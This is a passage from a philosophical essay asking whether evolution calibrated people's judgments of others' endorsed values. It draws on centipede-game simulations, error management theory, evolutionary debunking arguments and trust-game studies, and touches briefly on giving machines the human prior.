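Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, found another false belief that can survive selection. They studied the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game by taking most of a pot or to let it grow. In the four-step version, the pot starts at 0.50 and doubles with every pass. The player who takes gets 80 percent of it. If neither player takes, the pot doubles a last time and the first player gets 80 percent.

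At step four, the second player should take, since taking pays 3.20 and passing leads to only 1.60. The first player should therefore take at step three, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so the first player should take 0.40 at the start. People rarely do this, and most experimental games end between one-third and two-thirds of the way through.

Each simulated player has a starting belief about when people take and a fixed number of reasoning steps. For example, Alice may believe at first that a player takes at step three. She imagines that Bob will expect this and take at step two, so she takes at step one. Players sometimes make mistakes in their reasoning. More successful strategies spread through a population of 500.

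At the settings that best matched human play, two steps of reasoning were the most common and more than three were rare, again even though the model did not penalize deeper reasoning. Players who reasoned about others also tended to start out too optimistic, believing that others would wait longer than they did. Selection in the model acts on when a player takes the pot, so an overly optimistic starting belief does no harm if a couple of steps of reasoning turn it into a profitable move.

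This result is more fragile than the one about coordination. Lenaerts and colleagues tuned the strength of selection and the rate of slips to fit the human data, and they focused on the reasoning rule that fit best. Under two other rules, selection favored players who took no reasoning steps or only one. When the pot stayed the same size throughout the game, the optimism disappeared and players who did not reason about others did best. The model shows that selection can favor a mistaken view of other people, but it is weak evidence that human optimism arose this way.

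### When one mistake costs more than another

*Error Management Theory* (Haselton and Buss, 2000) gives a more general reason to expect skewed mind reading. Haselton and Buss argue that selection should push judgments toward the less harmful mistake, even if this means more mistakes overall. Fire alarms are designed on the same principle. A false alarm over burnt toast is a nuisance, but a missed fire can be fatal, so designers build alarms that err toward going off.

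Suppose strangers camp near Tomas's band on 100 nights, with a 20 percent chance each night that they plan to attack. The band loses one unit if it flees for no reason and nine if it stays put during an attack. A band that always flees will be wrong on about 80 nights and lose about 80 units, while a band that never flees will be wrong on only about 20 nights but lose about 180 units. More generally, if missing a threat does z times as much harm as a false alarm, acting is the better choice whenever the probability of the threat is greater than 1/(1 + z), which is 10 percent in this example.

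The band that always flees strangers could know that an attack is unlikely and run anyway. This is the main criticism in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010), which argues that selection favors biased behavior when one kind of error does more harm than the other, but that biased belief needs a further explanation. For instance, accurate probabilities might be too demanding for a brain to compute, so a belief that errs in the safe direction could be the best available. McKay and Efferson also show that many combinations of beliefs about the odds and the stakes would produce the same behavior, so an onlooker cannot tell from the flight alone what the band believes.

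The theory's best-known case is the tendency of heterosexual men to see sexual interest in women who are only being friendly. According to Haselton and Buss, an ancestral man who pursued an uninterested woman wasted some time, while one who overlooked an interested woman lost a chance to have children. They predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment, because a woman who trusted the wrong man might have had to raise a child alone.

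In the second of two studies, 289 undergraduates rated themselves, their own sex and the opposite sex on a scale from −3 to +3.

| What students rated | Opposite sex's rating | Same sex's rating of others | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's sexual intent | 0.12 | −0.34 | −1.69 |
| Men's intent to commit | −1.27 | −0.99 | 0.55 |

Both predictions held with either of the other two columns as the comparison. Men rated women's sexual intent higher than women did, and women rated men's commitment lower than men did.

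It is much less clear how wrong the men were because, as Haselton and Buss acknowledge, there is no objective measure of intentions. Women may understate their own interest to protect their reputations and overstate that of their rivals, so Haselton and Buss assume that the truth lies somewhere between the two ratings. But those ratings are 1.35 points apart, and the men's rating is 0.46 above the higher one. The men's error could therefore be anywhere from slight (0.46 points) to very large (1.81 points).

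Haselton and Buss also predicted that the bias would vanish when men judged their sisters, and men did rate their sisters' sexual intent about a point lower than other women's. But women's ratings dropped even more when they judged their brothers, which the theory had not predicted. They rated their brothers' sexual intent lower than men rated their own. Perhaps people of both sexes just prefer not to think of their siblings in this way.

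The basic sex difference has held up well in later research, but its explanation is still disputed. *Instrumental Flirting* describes a meta-analysis by La France and colleagues in which men perceived more sexuality than women did in people of both sexes. This fits the older idea that men see the whole social world in more sexual terms. But in one part of Haselton and Buss's second study, women attributed more sexual intent to men than the men reported, which counts against that idea. The review *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age* presents the evolutionary account alongside explanations based on media influence or limited attention to ambiguous cues. McKay and Efferson add that men and women might reasonably start from different expectations because they have had different experiences.

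The bias may also arise because people project their own interest onto others. Samara, Roth and Kret (2021), in *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness*, note that recently observed sex differences in projection and mating strategy have revived the debate. *Love Through a Distorted Lens* cites several studies in which projection may account for the bias. If men are on average more interested than the women they meet, projection alone would make them overestimate women's interest. Selection might still have favored projection because it led to fewer missed opportunities, so this explanation does not refute error management theory, but it does make the bias weaker evidence that selection shaped men's judgments of women according to the consequences of getting them wrong.

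## The argument that selection leaves attributions of endorsed values uncalibrated

Ada eats equally well whether or not she knows that Ben regrets his palm wine, so selection in that model cannot correct her if she is wrong about the regret. The same reasoning supports a general argument about the human prior, the assumptions people use to interpret one another's behavior.

1. Selection calibrates a class of attributions only if their accuracy affected fitness, meaning how many descendants people tended to leave.
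2. Attributions affected fitness through the behavior they helped people anticipate.
3. Different attributions of endorsed value often predict the same behavior.
4. No other process supplied the calibration.

Therefore, evolved priors are not, by their origin, evidence about endorsed values.

Nobody seems to have published this argument as a whole, but most of its parts are in print. Premise 1 adapts a principle that Wilkins and Griffiths use in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains* to decide which beliefs evolution gives us reason to trust. Premise 2 describes how mind reading benefits the mind reader in models such as Robalino and Robson's. Premise 3 combines Armstrong and Mindermann's result that very different wants can fit the same behavior with Watson's point that people can want things they don't value. Premise 4 fills a gap left by the others. None of these authors draws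 the conclusion. Premises 2 and 4 are easy to doubt, since people choose their partners as well as predict them, and they learn about one another by talking.

### Missing support

The argument belongs to a family that Kahane (2011) analyzes in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person believes something. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it does not track the truth. It follows that the person's belief is unjustified. People could therefore be right about what others value even if the argument succeeds.

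Suppose a neighbor flips a coin to decide whether Tomas values revenge, and concludes that he does. The coin explains her belief but has no connection with his values, so she should stop relying on it once she realizes this. But she shouldn't conclude that he values peace, because the coin is no evidence of that either.

Bayes's rule gives the same result. If 60 percent of observers feel at first sight that a man like Tomas values revenge, and the figure is the same whether or not he does, then hearing one observer's impression doesn't change the odds that he does. A prior that was usually wrong would be more useful, because we could believe the opposite of each impression it produced.

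Kahane holds that the causal premise is met only if the off-track process leaves no room for any process that tracks the truth. He discusses a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, Marx might later have found good reasons for them, and those reasons might be what kept him convinced. Similarly, someone may start with an evolved hunch about Tomas and then spend ten years talking to him. The argument applies to the hunch, but it applies to the later opinion only if the conversations added nothing.

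The argument may lower an observer's confidence in a hunch about Tomas, but it does not show that every belief about another person's endorsed values is irrational. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova prefers the principle that we must give up a belief when we have good reason to think it mistaken, and she allows that an off-track influence gives some reason for worry. A debunker might claim, more strongly, that we cannot rationally keep a belief unless we have a good independent reason to think it true. That standard would also stop us trusting our senses, since we cannot check all of them without using any of them.

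Even if only the modest conclusion is correct, an engineer who follows Armstrong's proposal to give machines the human prior cannot defend that prior simply by pointing out that evolution produced it.

### The Milvian bridge

Evolution surely gives us reason to trust some of our beliefs, and Wilkins and Griffiths offer a test for which ones. A domain has a Milvian bridge if its facts are connected to the evolutionary success of beliefs about them closely enough to make those beliefs reasonable to accept and act on. The name, already used in Griffiths and Wilkins's *When do evolutionary explanations of belief debunk belief?* (2010), comes from the battle of the Milvian Bridge in 312. Tradition held that Constantine won it because his Christian beliefs were true and his opponents' pagan beliefs were false.

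Many writers have argued that selection favors useful beliefs whether or not they are true. Wilkins and Griffiths think this confuses an end with a means to it. Some frogs signal to one another by waving a leg, which is quiet and also works in noisy places. Biologists can sensibly ask which advantage selection favored. It was probably the second, because leg-waving has evolved several times in species that live in loud, fast-running streams. But it would make no sense to ask whether selection favored leg-waving for working in noise or for increasing fitness, because working in noise is how it increased fitness. True beliefs may likewise be useful because they are true.

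Wilkins and Griffiths also argue from the brain's energy use. The human brain is about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its oxygen, so it must have provided some advantage. They find it hard to see what its basic function could be other than tracking truth, since actions based on false beliefs tend to fail. In their view, shortcuts and biases don't count against this, because accuracy takes energy and avoiding one kind of error often means risking another. Organisms do as well as possible if they get "as much relevant truth as they can afford" and accept no more error than they must.

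This reasoning works well for common sense. Wilkins and Griffiths borrow their examples from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who was certain that he had a body, that other people had bodies, and that those people knew similar things about themselves. The bridge therefore covers some beliefs about other minds. A man who wrongly thinks that his enemy hasn't seen him may die as a result. The bridge plausibly also covers beliefs about action-guiding preferences, since Ada gets less to eat if she is wrong about which item Ben will take.

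According to Wilkins and Griffiths, there is no such link between selection and truth for moral beliefs, because evolutionary explanations of morality don't mention any advantage from detecting objective moral facts. They cite Darwin's suggestion that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The feeling of duty could spread through such a society whether or not the duty was real.

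This verdict is controversial. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether the evolutionary histories proposed by two leading debunkers, Sharon Street and Richard Joyce, are plausible. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* objects that if people hold some moral beliefs partly because they recognize good reasons for them, an explanation that mentions only empirical causes is incomplete, as it would be for mathematical beliefs.

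### Describing a value and approving of it

The argument about attributions does not depend on settling this dispute, because "Tomas values peace" is a claim about Tomas, not about whether peace is worth valuing. A visitor to Darwin's imaginary hive who reported that the unmarried women endorsed killing their brothers would be right about the women, even if the killings were wrong. People could thus be excellent at identifying one another's values even if they were hopeless at judging what is valuable.

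This distinction makes the argument harder to establish. We can't apply Wilkins and Griffiths's verdict on morality to mind reading, because endorsed values are psychological facts about particular people. Selection could in principle have favored accuracy about them, just as it favored accuracy about where an enemy was looking. Defenders of the argument have to use premise 3 to explain why selection did not favor this accuracy.

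Kahane points out that debunking a person's evaluative beliefs presupposes objectivism, the view that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes. If values depend on our attitudes instead, there are no independent values for evolution to have missed. But even on that view, Tomas has attitudes that an observer can be mistaken about. The argument about attributions therefore applies equally whichever theory of value is correct, at least where there is a fact about what Tomas endorses.

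In practice, observers may not separate the two kinds of judgment. If an observer assumes that Tomas must value peace deep down because peace is good, any distortion in the observer's moral beliefs will also affect the attribution.

### Selection for and selection of

Premise 1 has a weakness, because a trait can become common without doing anything useful. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection *for* a trait, where having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, from selection *of* a trait, where organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the cause.

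He illustrates this with a toy that sorts marbles. In the version he discusses, the filter has round holes and all the round marbles happen to be red, so only red marbles get through. There is selection of red marbles, but the filter sorts by shape, and a round green marble would also have passed.

Accuracy about endorsed values could be like the color of the marbles. Most people approve of much of what they do. An observer who thinks a mother wants to feed her child will usually predict her behavior correctly and also be right about what she values. Selection for good predictions would then also produce much accuracy about endorsed values, even if that accuracy never helped anyone.

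This qualification is serious because attributions can be accurate even when their accuracy is a by-product. Someone who knows how the toy works can safely bet that the next marble through the filter will be red, as long as the two properties still go together. For the same reason, an evolved prior may be a decent guide to endorsed values in ordinary cases where people do what they approve of.

The by-product disappears when people act in ways they don't approve of. If reading B is correct and Tomas joins the raids under pressure, he is like the round green marble, and an observer who attributes a love of revenge to him predicts his behavior well but is wrong about what he values. Addiction can also make people act in ways they don't approve of. Premise 1 is therefore most convincing if we restrict it to cases like these, where a good record of predictions isn't enough to show what someone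 values.

A philosophical dispute about frogs shows how little a history of selection may settle. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes how leopard frogs snap at small dark things that move past them. Philosophers usually simplify the biology and suppose that these were mostly flies where the frogs evolved. They disagree about whether the frog's brain represents a fly or just a small dark moving thing, since detecting either would have fed the frog's ancestors.

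A popular answer is to imagine cases where flies are not the dark things frogs detect. If the dark things had been pellets, the mechanism would not have evolved, and if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles. On this view, the mechanism must therefore be for detecting flies. Goode and Griffiths objected that the same test leads to absurdity, because frogs would not have evolved to catch flies if flies had done nothing for the frogs' fitness. By that reasoning, every animal would represent only "fitness-enhancing things". Artiga argues that both sides misuse Sober's distinction.

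We can apply the test to mind reading by supposing that people's endorsed values had borne no relation to their behavior. By premise 2, our ancestors would then have gained nothing by tracking those values, and selection would have favored attention to whatever did predict behavior. This suggests that selection was for accuracy about motives. It doesn't tell us what people mean when they talk about someone's values, and the problem with the frogs is a good reason not to use the test for that. People may sincerely mean what Tomas would endorse, even though selection only corrected their ancestors' mistakes about what would motivate others.

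### Objections to the bridge

Kyriacou, in *Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that the Milvian bridge principle fails its own test, since believing it can hardly have helped anyone survive in the Pleistocene. Wilkins and Griffiths let people justify scientific beliefs indirectly, by checking them with faculties that pass the test, and they might defend their principle in the same way. Kyriacou would probably reject this, because he thinks any such defense relies on norms about what people ought to believe, and that a consistent debunker would have to give up those norms along with moral ones.

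He also complains that Wilkins and Griffiths never say clearly what common sense includes. If it covers whatever ordinary people take themselves to know, it includes many moral and religious beliefs. If it covers only everyday natural facts, some philosophers would say that moral facts are among them. This matters here because "Tomas wishes the raids would stop" sounds like common sense. To tell whether such a belief has a bridge, we have to ask how much getting it wrong would have harmed our ancestors, whether or not we call it common sense.

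Finally, Kyriacou accuses Wilkins and Griffiths of begging the question by assuming that the ordinary objects of perception exist. A skeptic who refused to assume this could debunk perception the way they debunk religion. Kyriacou regards his objections as a presumptive rather than conclusive case.

They count more against the bridge as a general theory of justification than against premise 1. Premise 1 is only that selection cannot improve a kind of accuracy that makes no difference to fitness. We can accept it without trusting every belief that helped our ancestors or rejecting every belief that didn't. Kyriacou himself notes that a lack of evolutionary support does not make a belief false or unjustified, because other evidence may support it.

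Boucher (2020), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism*, accepts that our faculties for forming everyday beliefs probably have the function of tracking truth, but denies that this makes them reliable. The function of sperm, for example, is to fertilize an egg, yet almost none of them do. In experiments by John Garcia, rats made ill by radiation later avoided a distinctive food they had recently eaten. Rats in the wild that blame a new food for their illness must often be wrong, but the habit protects them from poison.

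Even if knowing whether strangers truly endorsed violence sometimes saved lives, that would not be enough to make people accurate about endorsed values. Selection might still have favored assuming the worst, as with the band that always flees. Premise 1 states only a minimum condition for calibration, so attributions could meet it and still be badly skewed.

Boucher's own solution starts from our confidence that everyday beliefs are true, then uses evolution to explain how we came to have them. A defender of the human prior might likewise start from the claim that we obviously know what our close friends value, which is reasonable for some friends and some values. But the strategy requires starting beliefs that are more certain than any argument against them, and few beliefs about what another person would endorse are as certain as the belief that one has hands.

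Another objection concerns the difference between the causes of a belief and the reasons for it. In *Milvian Bridges in Science, Religion, and Theology*, Launonen and Visala recount Jong and Visala's example of the chemist August Kekulé, who reportedly worked out the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake that caught its own tail. Experiments later confirmed his theory, although the dream was not evidence for it. Similarly, an observer's instinctive impression of Tomas could be a useful starting point if the observer then looks for evidence. This is compatible with the argument, which is only that the impression's evolutionary origin is not itself such evidence.

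Launonen and Visala also report Taylor Davis's attempt to rebuild the argument using cultural selection instead of genetic selection. Davis argues that scientific beliefs spread because they yield accurate predictions, while religious beliefs spread because they encourage cooperation. If customs for understanding other people can also spread because they are accurate, that casts doubt on premise 4.

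### How rare is too rare?

Premise 3 is that different attributions of endorsed value *often* predict the same behavior. That may not be enough to support the argument, since selection can build up a very small advantage over many generations. Some invented numbers for Tomas's band show how small that advantage can be.

Suppose that readings A and B call for different responses in 1 percent of encounters, and that responding correctly in those encounters raises fitness by 2 percent. Averaged over all encounters, the right reading gives an observer an advantage of 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002.

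Luck also affects which genes spread, especially in small populations. As a rough rule, selection outweighs luck only when an advantage is greater than 1/(2Ne), where Ne, the effective population size, is the size of an idealized population in which luck would matter as much as it does in the real one. If Ne is 10,000, the threshold is 0.00005, and the advantage of reading Tomas correctly, 0.0002, is four times as large. A single new mutation that added this much to fitness per copy would still have only about a 0.04 percent chance of eventually spreading to everyone. But that is eight times the chance of a mutation with no effect, and such mutations will occur more than once over a long enough period.

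So selection could in principle favor accuracy that matters in only one encounter in a hundred. But if the extra attention, memory or brain tissue needed for this accuracy reduces fitness by 0.0003, the observer who reads Tomas correctly has a net fitness loss of 0.0001, and selection acts against the ability.

| Share of encounters where the right reading matters | Average advantage | Cost | Net effect on fitness | Likely result when Ne is 10,000 |
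|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.0002 | Selection favors accuracy |
| 1 percent | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | −0.0001 | Selection works against it |
| 2 percent | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | Selection favors accuracy |
| 0.1 percent | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.00002 | Luck outweighs selection |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | Selection has nothing to act on |

If noticing differences in endorsed values lowers fitness by 0.0003, whether selection favors it depends on whether the right reading matters in 1 percent of encounters or 2 percent, and nobody can count the encounters of people who lived a hundred thousand years ago. The size of the fitness reduction is just as uncertain. Brains use a lot of energy, but an observer who already tracks Tomas's motives might be able to track what he endorses with almost no extra energy. The argument therefore needs a stronger version of premise 3: differences in endorsed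 values changed the best response too rarely, or by too little, for noticing them to increase fitness overall. That may be true, but showing that the differences rarely mattered is not enough to prove it.

The stronger premise is more plausible when we consider which encounters would reveal endorsement. Tomas's response to the offer of mediation mainly shows what motivates him, and a man ashamed of his craving for revenge might refuse the offer just as an unashamed one would. The two might act differently only if a friend offered to take them away hunting until tempers cooled, which the ashamed man would accept. If such chances arise in one encounter in a thousand and are again worth 2 percent of fitness, the advantage is 0.00002, which is below the threshold even if the ability has no drawbacks. Selection could then have made people good at reading motives while barely affecting how well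 they judged which of their motives others endorsed.

Idealized values are a simpler case. Nobody has ever met a Tomas with full information and perfectly clear reasoning, so no observer has ever benefited from predicting what he would do. The direct advantage of being right about him is therefore exactly zero. That is below the threshold even in a larger population with an Ne of one million, which lowers it to 0.0000005.

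This does not apply to every claim about a better-informed Tomas. Someone who correctly expects him to call off the raid when he learns that his brother died in a fall can tell him about the fall and perhaps save several lives. People often learn things and calm down, and selection could have favored observers who foresaw how this would change them. Foreseeing the change gives no advantage only for improvements that no one ever undergoes. An evolved prior could still be right about what Tomas would want after such an improvement, but only if what he would want resembled something he wanted under conditions that people did encounter.

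## Ways in which others' endorsed values could have affected survival and reproduction

Ada gained nothing by knowing that Ben regretted his wine, but only because she had so few options in the model. She picked a basket and Ben picked an item from it. She couldn't argue with him, keep the wine out of his sight or find another partner.

Suppose Ada can now hide the wine before Ben arrives. If he is trying to give up drink, he will be grateful the next day and share his catch, which is worth 3 units to her. If he is happy with his drinking, he will be annoyed, and she will lose 3 units. Either way, Ben takes the wine whenever it is on offer, so the ranking Ada learned by watching him doesn't help her decide whether to hide it. She should hide it only if she thinks he more likely than not regrets his drinking. She will do better if she can tell whether he does, so selection could favor that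 ability.

### Changing people's minds

In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman argue that psychologists have put too much emphasis on prediction. People also use theory of mind to plan how to change what others think, feel and do, which has different requirements than predicting behavior does.

In their main example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck and wrongly believes that it is in the north parking lot. His friend Grace knows that it has moved to the south lot. Harold uses the building's south door only on days when the truck is in the south lot, so his use of that door is an excellent predictor of where he will eat. But sending him out through the south door wouldn't help, because he would still walk north. Grace has to change his belief, perhaps by telling him to look out of a south window. Someone who knows only which events occur together can predict Harold's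 behavior but can't influence it.

An elder who wants to end the raids has the same problem with Tomas. If he values revenge (reading A), she needs to change his view of the neighbors, perhaps by telling him how his brother really died. If he values peace but gives in to his cousins (reading B), she should talk to the cousins. She can't tell which reading is right from his record of joining 19 raids in 20, and if she chooses wrongly, more people may die. She needs to know what Tomas would come to accept, which is close to what he would stand by after ordinary reflection. She can learn this from how he answers her arguments, what he offers in return, and whether he keeps a truce when nobody is watching.

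Teachers also have to predict how a learner's mind will change. Ho and colleagues describe research in which people moved through a grid where some squares carried a penalty. Showing a learner which squares to avoid differs from just avoiding them, because the demonstrator has to plan around what the learner will conclude. Similarly, a parent teaching a child to share meat must judge which lessons the child will come to believe in and which the child will obey only while being watched.

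However, people can influence one another without knowing what anyone endorses. Ho and colleagues point out that the thought "Harold wants Lebanese" leaves out why he wants it and how strongly. A rumor that the truck's food is poisoned would put him off, as would filling him up with pizza. The elder could likewise shame Tomas, flatter him or get him drunk on the night of the raid. Knowing what he endorses helps her most when the effect must last after she goes home.

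Persuasion does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either. If Tomas's wants and planner were both reversed, he would respond to each of the elder's speeches in exactly the same way. So although persuaders can learn to tell reading A from reading B, no amount of practice could rule out this reversal.

It is also unclear how often people plan this way. Ho and colleagues think that habit explains much of how people influence one another and planning matters most in new situations. They add that existing experiments offer people only a narrow range of goals and actions. Their review makes a good case that people now use theory of mind to influence others as well as to predict their behavior, but it does not measure what our ancestors gained from using it to influence others.

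### Regret, apology and gratitude

Ada's decision about the wine depends on how Ben will feel about it the next day. People give many clues to such feelings when they apologize, repay what they took, or thank those who stopped them, and sometimes they ask for help in advance. Ho and colleagues mention that people use reminders and commitment devices to manage their own future states of mind. If Ben asks Ada to keep the wine away from him at the next feast, she learns directly which of his desires he wants to act on.

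Foreseeing regret could also have helped people decide whom to forgive. Suppose Tomas apologizes to the neighbors for a raid. They lose one unit through needless feuding if they reject a sincere apology, and four units in the next attack if they accept an insincere one. They should then forgive him only if they are more than 80 percent sure he is sincere. Better judges of sincerity would do better on average, but those who couldn't judge it well would do best to assume the apology was insincere, as Haselton and Buss's theory implies.

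This route is plausible but has little direct experimental support. According to Ho and colleagues, researchers have computational models that predict emotions such as Harold's disappointment at an empty parking lot, but still lack good tasks for studying how people plan to make someone feel relieved.

The argument also covers only the attitudes people later express. Ben's remorse may come from a hangover, or from a strict upbringing whose rules he no longer accepts. If he thanks Ada, she still gets her share of the catch, whether or not he would endorse his remorse on reflection. Selection would therefore favor predicting what people will say and feel afterward. Those later attitudes often match what people would endorse on reflection, especially if they keep expressing them for months.

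### Choosing a partner for the long term

Ada could also leave Ben and hunt with someone else. Suppose two other men, Carl and Dov, have shared their meat on every hunt. Carl thinks it would be wrong to abandon a partner, while Dov shares because it has always suited him. They may behave the same way for years, until a famine comes and Dov leaves with the food.

A difference that shows up so rarely can still matter a great deal, because Ada's choice of partner has lasting effects. Suppose a bad partner lowers her expected number of descendants by 2 percent, and the ability to recognize commitment keeps one person in twenty from choosing such a partner. The average advantage is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, which is twenty times the level at which selection outweighs luck when the effective population size is 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how readings of a person's values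 could predict the same behavior in almost every encounter yet have very different consequences over a lifetime.

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that moral emotions help people make credible commitments. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating is a safer partner, even when cheating would benefit them. Baumard, André and Sperber proposed in 2013 that human morality evolved in a kind of market for partners, where people prefer those who deal fairly and gradually drop those who contribute less. If these accounts are right, ancestors who recognized lasting commitments in others would have had better partners.

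But Ada needs a commitment that governs behavior. If Carl sincerely believes in sharing but always gives in when he is hungry, and Dov never breaks his habit of sharing, she should choose Dov. PsyPost's *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* reports research in which people preferred more predictable agents regardless of the consequences of the agents' actions, even when those actions broke the rule against killing. The researchers also tested members of the Dani tribe. If people mainly want predictable partners, partner choice rewards correctly identifying others' endorsed values only when those values make behavior more predictable.

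### Do moral judgments reveal a good partner?

*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) tested whether people use others' moral opinions to decide whom to trust. Participants read about a runaway trolley that would kill five workers unless someone pushed a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. They then met one partner who approved of pushing him because it is better to save five lives than one, and another who said that killing is just wrong. Philosophers call the first judgment consequentialist and the second deontological.

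In one study, 219 participants imagined playing a trust game with each of two partners, one who rejected the killing and one who approved of it. In this game, an investor can send money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to send back. Participants sent 63 percent of their money to the partner who rejected the killing and 40 percent to the other. Given a choice, 80 percent of participants preferred to play with the one who rejected it. In a later study with real money, 144 participants each played with only one of the partners. They sent 59 percent to the one who rejected the killing and 40 percent to the one who approved of it.

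Agreement alone does not explain the preference, since participants who approved of pushing the stranger generally showed no preference for either partner. The preference was weaker but still present when the stranger fell through a trapdoor instead of being pushed. In the trust game, it disappeared when the dilemma was about diverting the trolley onto a track with one worker on it, which does not involve using the victim's body to stop the trolley. Everett and colleagues conclude that people trust those whose judgments show respect for others as persons.

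Two of their studies bear more directly on whether observers consider the values behind a verdict. In the first, 292 participants learned whether the partner had found the decision easy or difficult. They judged a partner who approved of the killing less harshly if the decision had been difficult, as if they saw the struggle as a sign of conscience. But the difficulty of the decision had no clear effect on how much money they sent.

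The second study, with 454 participants, described a trapped soldier whom the enemy would torture to death, and who begged his commander either to kill him or not to. Participants gave higher ratings and more money to partners whose judgments respected the soldier's wishes, though they did not expect significantly more money back from them. Among these partners, the reasons for their judgments made no significant difference. Duty to the soldier, a wish to reduce suffering and a flat ban on killing all earned about the same trust.

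FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one successful replication of the main finding, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. However, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) varied features of the dilemmas and found exceptions to the effect, which they report in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*.

Everett and colleagues measured whom people trusted but not whether that trust was deserved. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) measured both in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*.

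| What Capraro and colleagues measured | Partner rejected the killing | Partner approved of it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money investors sent | 69.2 percent | 57.7 percent |
| Share of the enlarged sum partners returned | 33.2 percent | 34.4 percent |
| Share people expected the partner to give a stranger | 30 percent | 24 percent |
| Share the partner actually gave | 22 percent | 24 percent |

Investors had 20 cents to send, which became 60 cents for the partner. Both kinds of partner returned about 20 cents on average, so investors gained nothing by favoring those who rejected the killing. Only 72 people played the partner's role in the trust game, so the study could have missed a small difference. Capraro and colleagues also mention another experiment in which people who made deontological judgments cooperated more, though in a hypothetical four-player game.

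These results are a problem for the partner-choice route. Capraro and colleagues point out that making such judgments could remain advantageous only if the judgments predicted behavior well, because people would otherwise learn to ignore them. Perhaps the judgments predict how someone treats friends better than how they treat anonymous strangers online. These investors also knew only one answer to an imaginary dilemma, whereas our ancestors could draw on years of shared hunts and quarrels.

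Ada mainly needs to know how much a partner cares about her, so a good partner for her may not be the most virtuous person in the band. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, 2018) distinguishes willingness to harm one person for the greater good from impartial beneficence, which means treating everyone's well-being as equally important. Capraro and colleagues cite a finding that people prefer a friend or spouse who would help a relative over one who would volunteer for a cause, but prefer the opposite in political leaders.

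### How much weight someone gives to others

Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, studied how people judge this from small, everyday choices. They assume that the total utility of a decision d for a person A, when it also affects another person B, is

U(d) = w_A × R_A(d) + w_B × R_B(d).

R_A and R_B are the rewards that A and B get from the decision. The weights w_A and w_B describe how much A cares about each reward. An observer who sees the decision, and knows what A likes and what A believes B likes, can infer the weights.

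In most of the experiments, A takes two treats from a box of two brownies and two cupcakes, and B gets the rest. Suppose A is Nina and B is Omar. Nina values a brownie at 2 and a cupcake at 1, and a second treat of the same kind is worth 60 percent as much as the first. Omar's tastes are equally strong, but Nina may not know which treat he prefers.

| What Nina takes | Her reward | Omar's expected reward if she doesn't know his taste | Omar's reward if he prefers cupcakes |
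|---|---|---|---|
| Two brownies | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| One of each | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Two cupcakes | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

If Nina doesn't know what Omar likes, taking one of each lowers her reward by 0.2 and raises his expected reward by 0.6. She will do this only if she gives his welfare more than a third of the weight she gives her own. But if she knows he prefers cupcakes, taking both brownies is best for both of them, and leaving him a mixture looks thoughtless.

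Participants reasoned in much the same way. They judged that a chooser who left one of each cared about the other person if the chooser didn't know that person's taste, but not if the chooser knew the person wanted cupcakes. Each of the four experiments had 40 participants. In the three where participants judged how much the chooser cared, their average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.89, 0.87 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. Simpler rules did worse. In the second experiment, a rule based only on the chooser's sacrifice had a correlation of 0.58, and one based only on the other person's reward had a correlation of 0.01.

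In the fourth experiment, participants learned how much the chooser cared and had to infer what the chooser knew. They expected caring people to know more about others' tastes. This suggests that reading others accurately could also have helped our ancestors by making them more attractive partners, if people treat knowledge of their wishes as a sign of affection.

As in Baker's maze experiments, the characters were fictional, so participants' judgments of them could not be right or wrong. The weights are also preferences that guide action, which people may not endorse. A father may give great weight to his son's pleasure but wish he could stop spoiling him. An observer who judges that weight correctly can predict that the father will give the boy another treat, without knowing that the father disapproves of doing so. Welfare weighting therefore explains how selection could have made people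 good at judging who will look after them, but it applies to endorsed values only when people approve of how much they care about others.

### Displaying values one does not hold

People who can fake the right values also benefit through all these routes. Dov will find a partner more easily if he talks like Carl. Davis and colleagues note that someone who helps a friend move house may only want to look helpful to mutual friends. They suggest that quieter acts reveal more about a person's values. A subway rider who leaves a seat free for a pregnant passenger seems less concerned with reputation than one who makes a show of offering it.

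Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, model how preferences evolve together with the ability to hide them. Each player has a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. A higher level reduces fitness but gives the player a chance of deceiving anyone at a lower level. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. When neither player deceives the other, each sees the other's preferences perfectly and responds to them.

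Heller and Mohlin prove that, in a broad class of games, a population can be stable only if everyone chooses the action that produces the largest combined payoff. It must also satisfy

g ≤ c, where c is the smallest value of k_n / q(n, 1).

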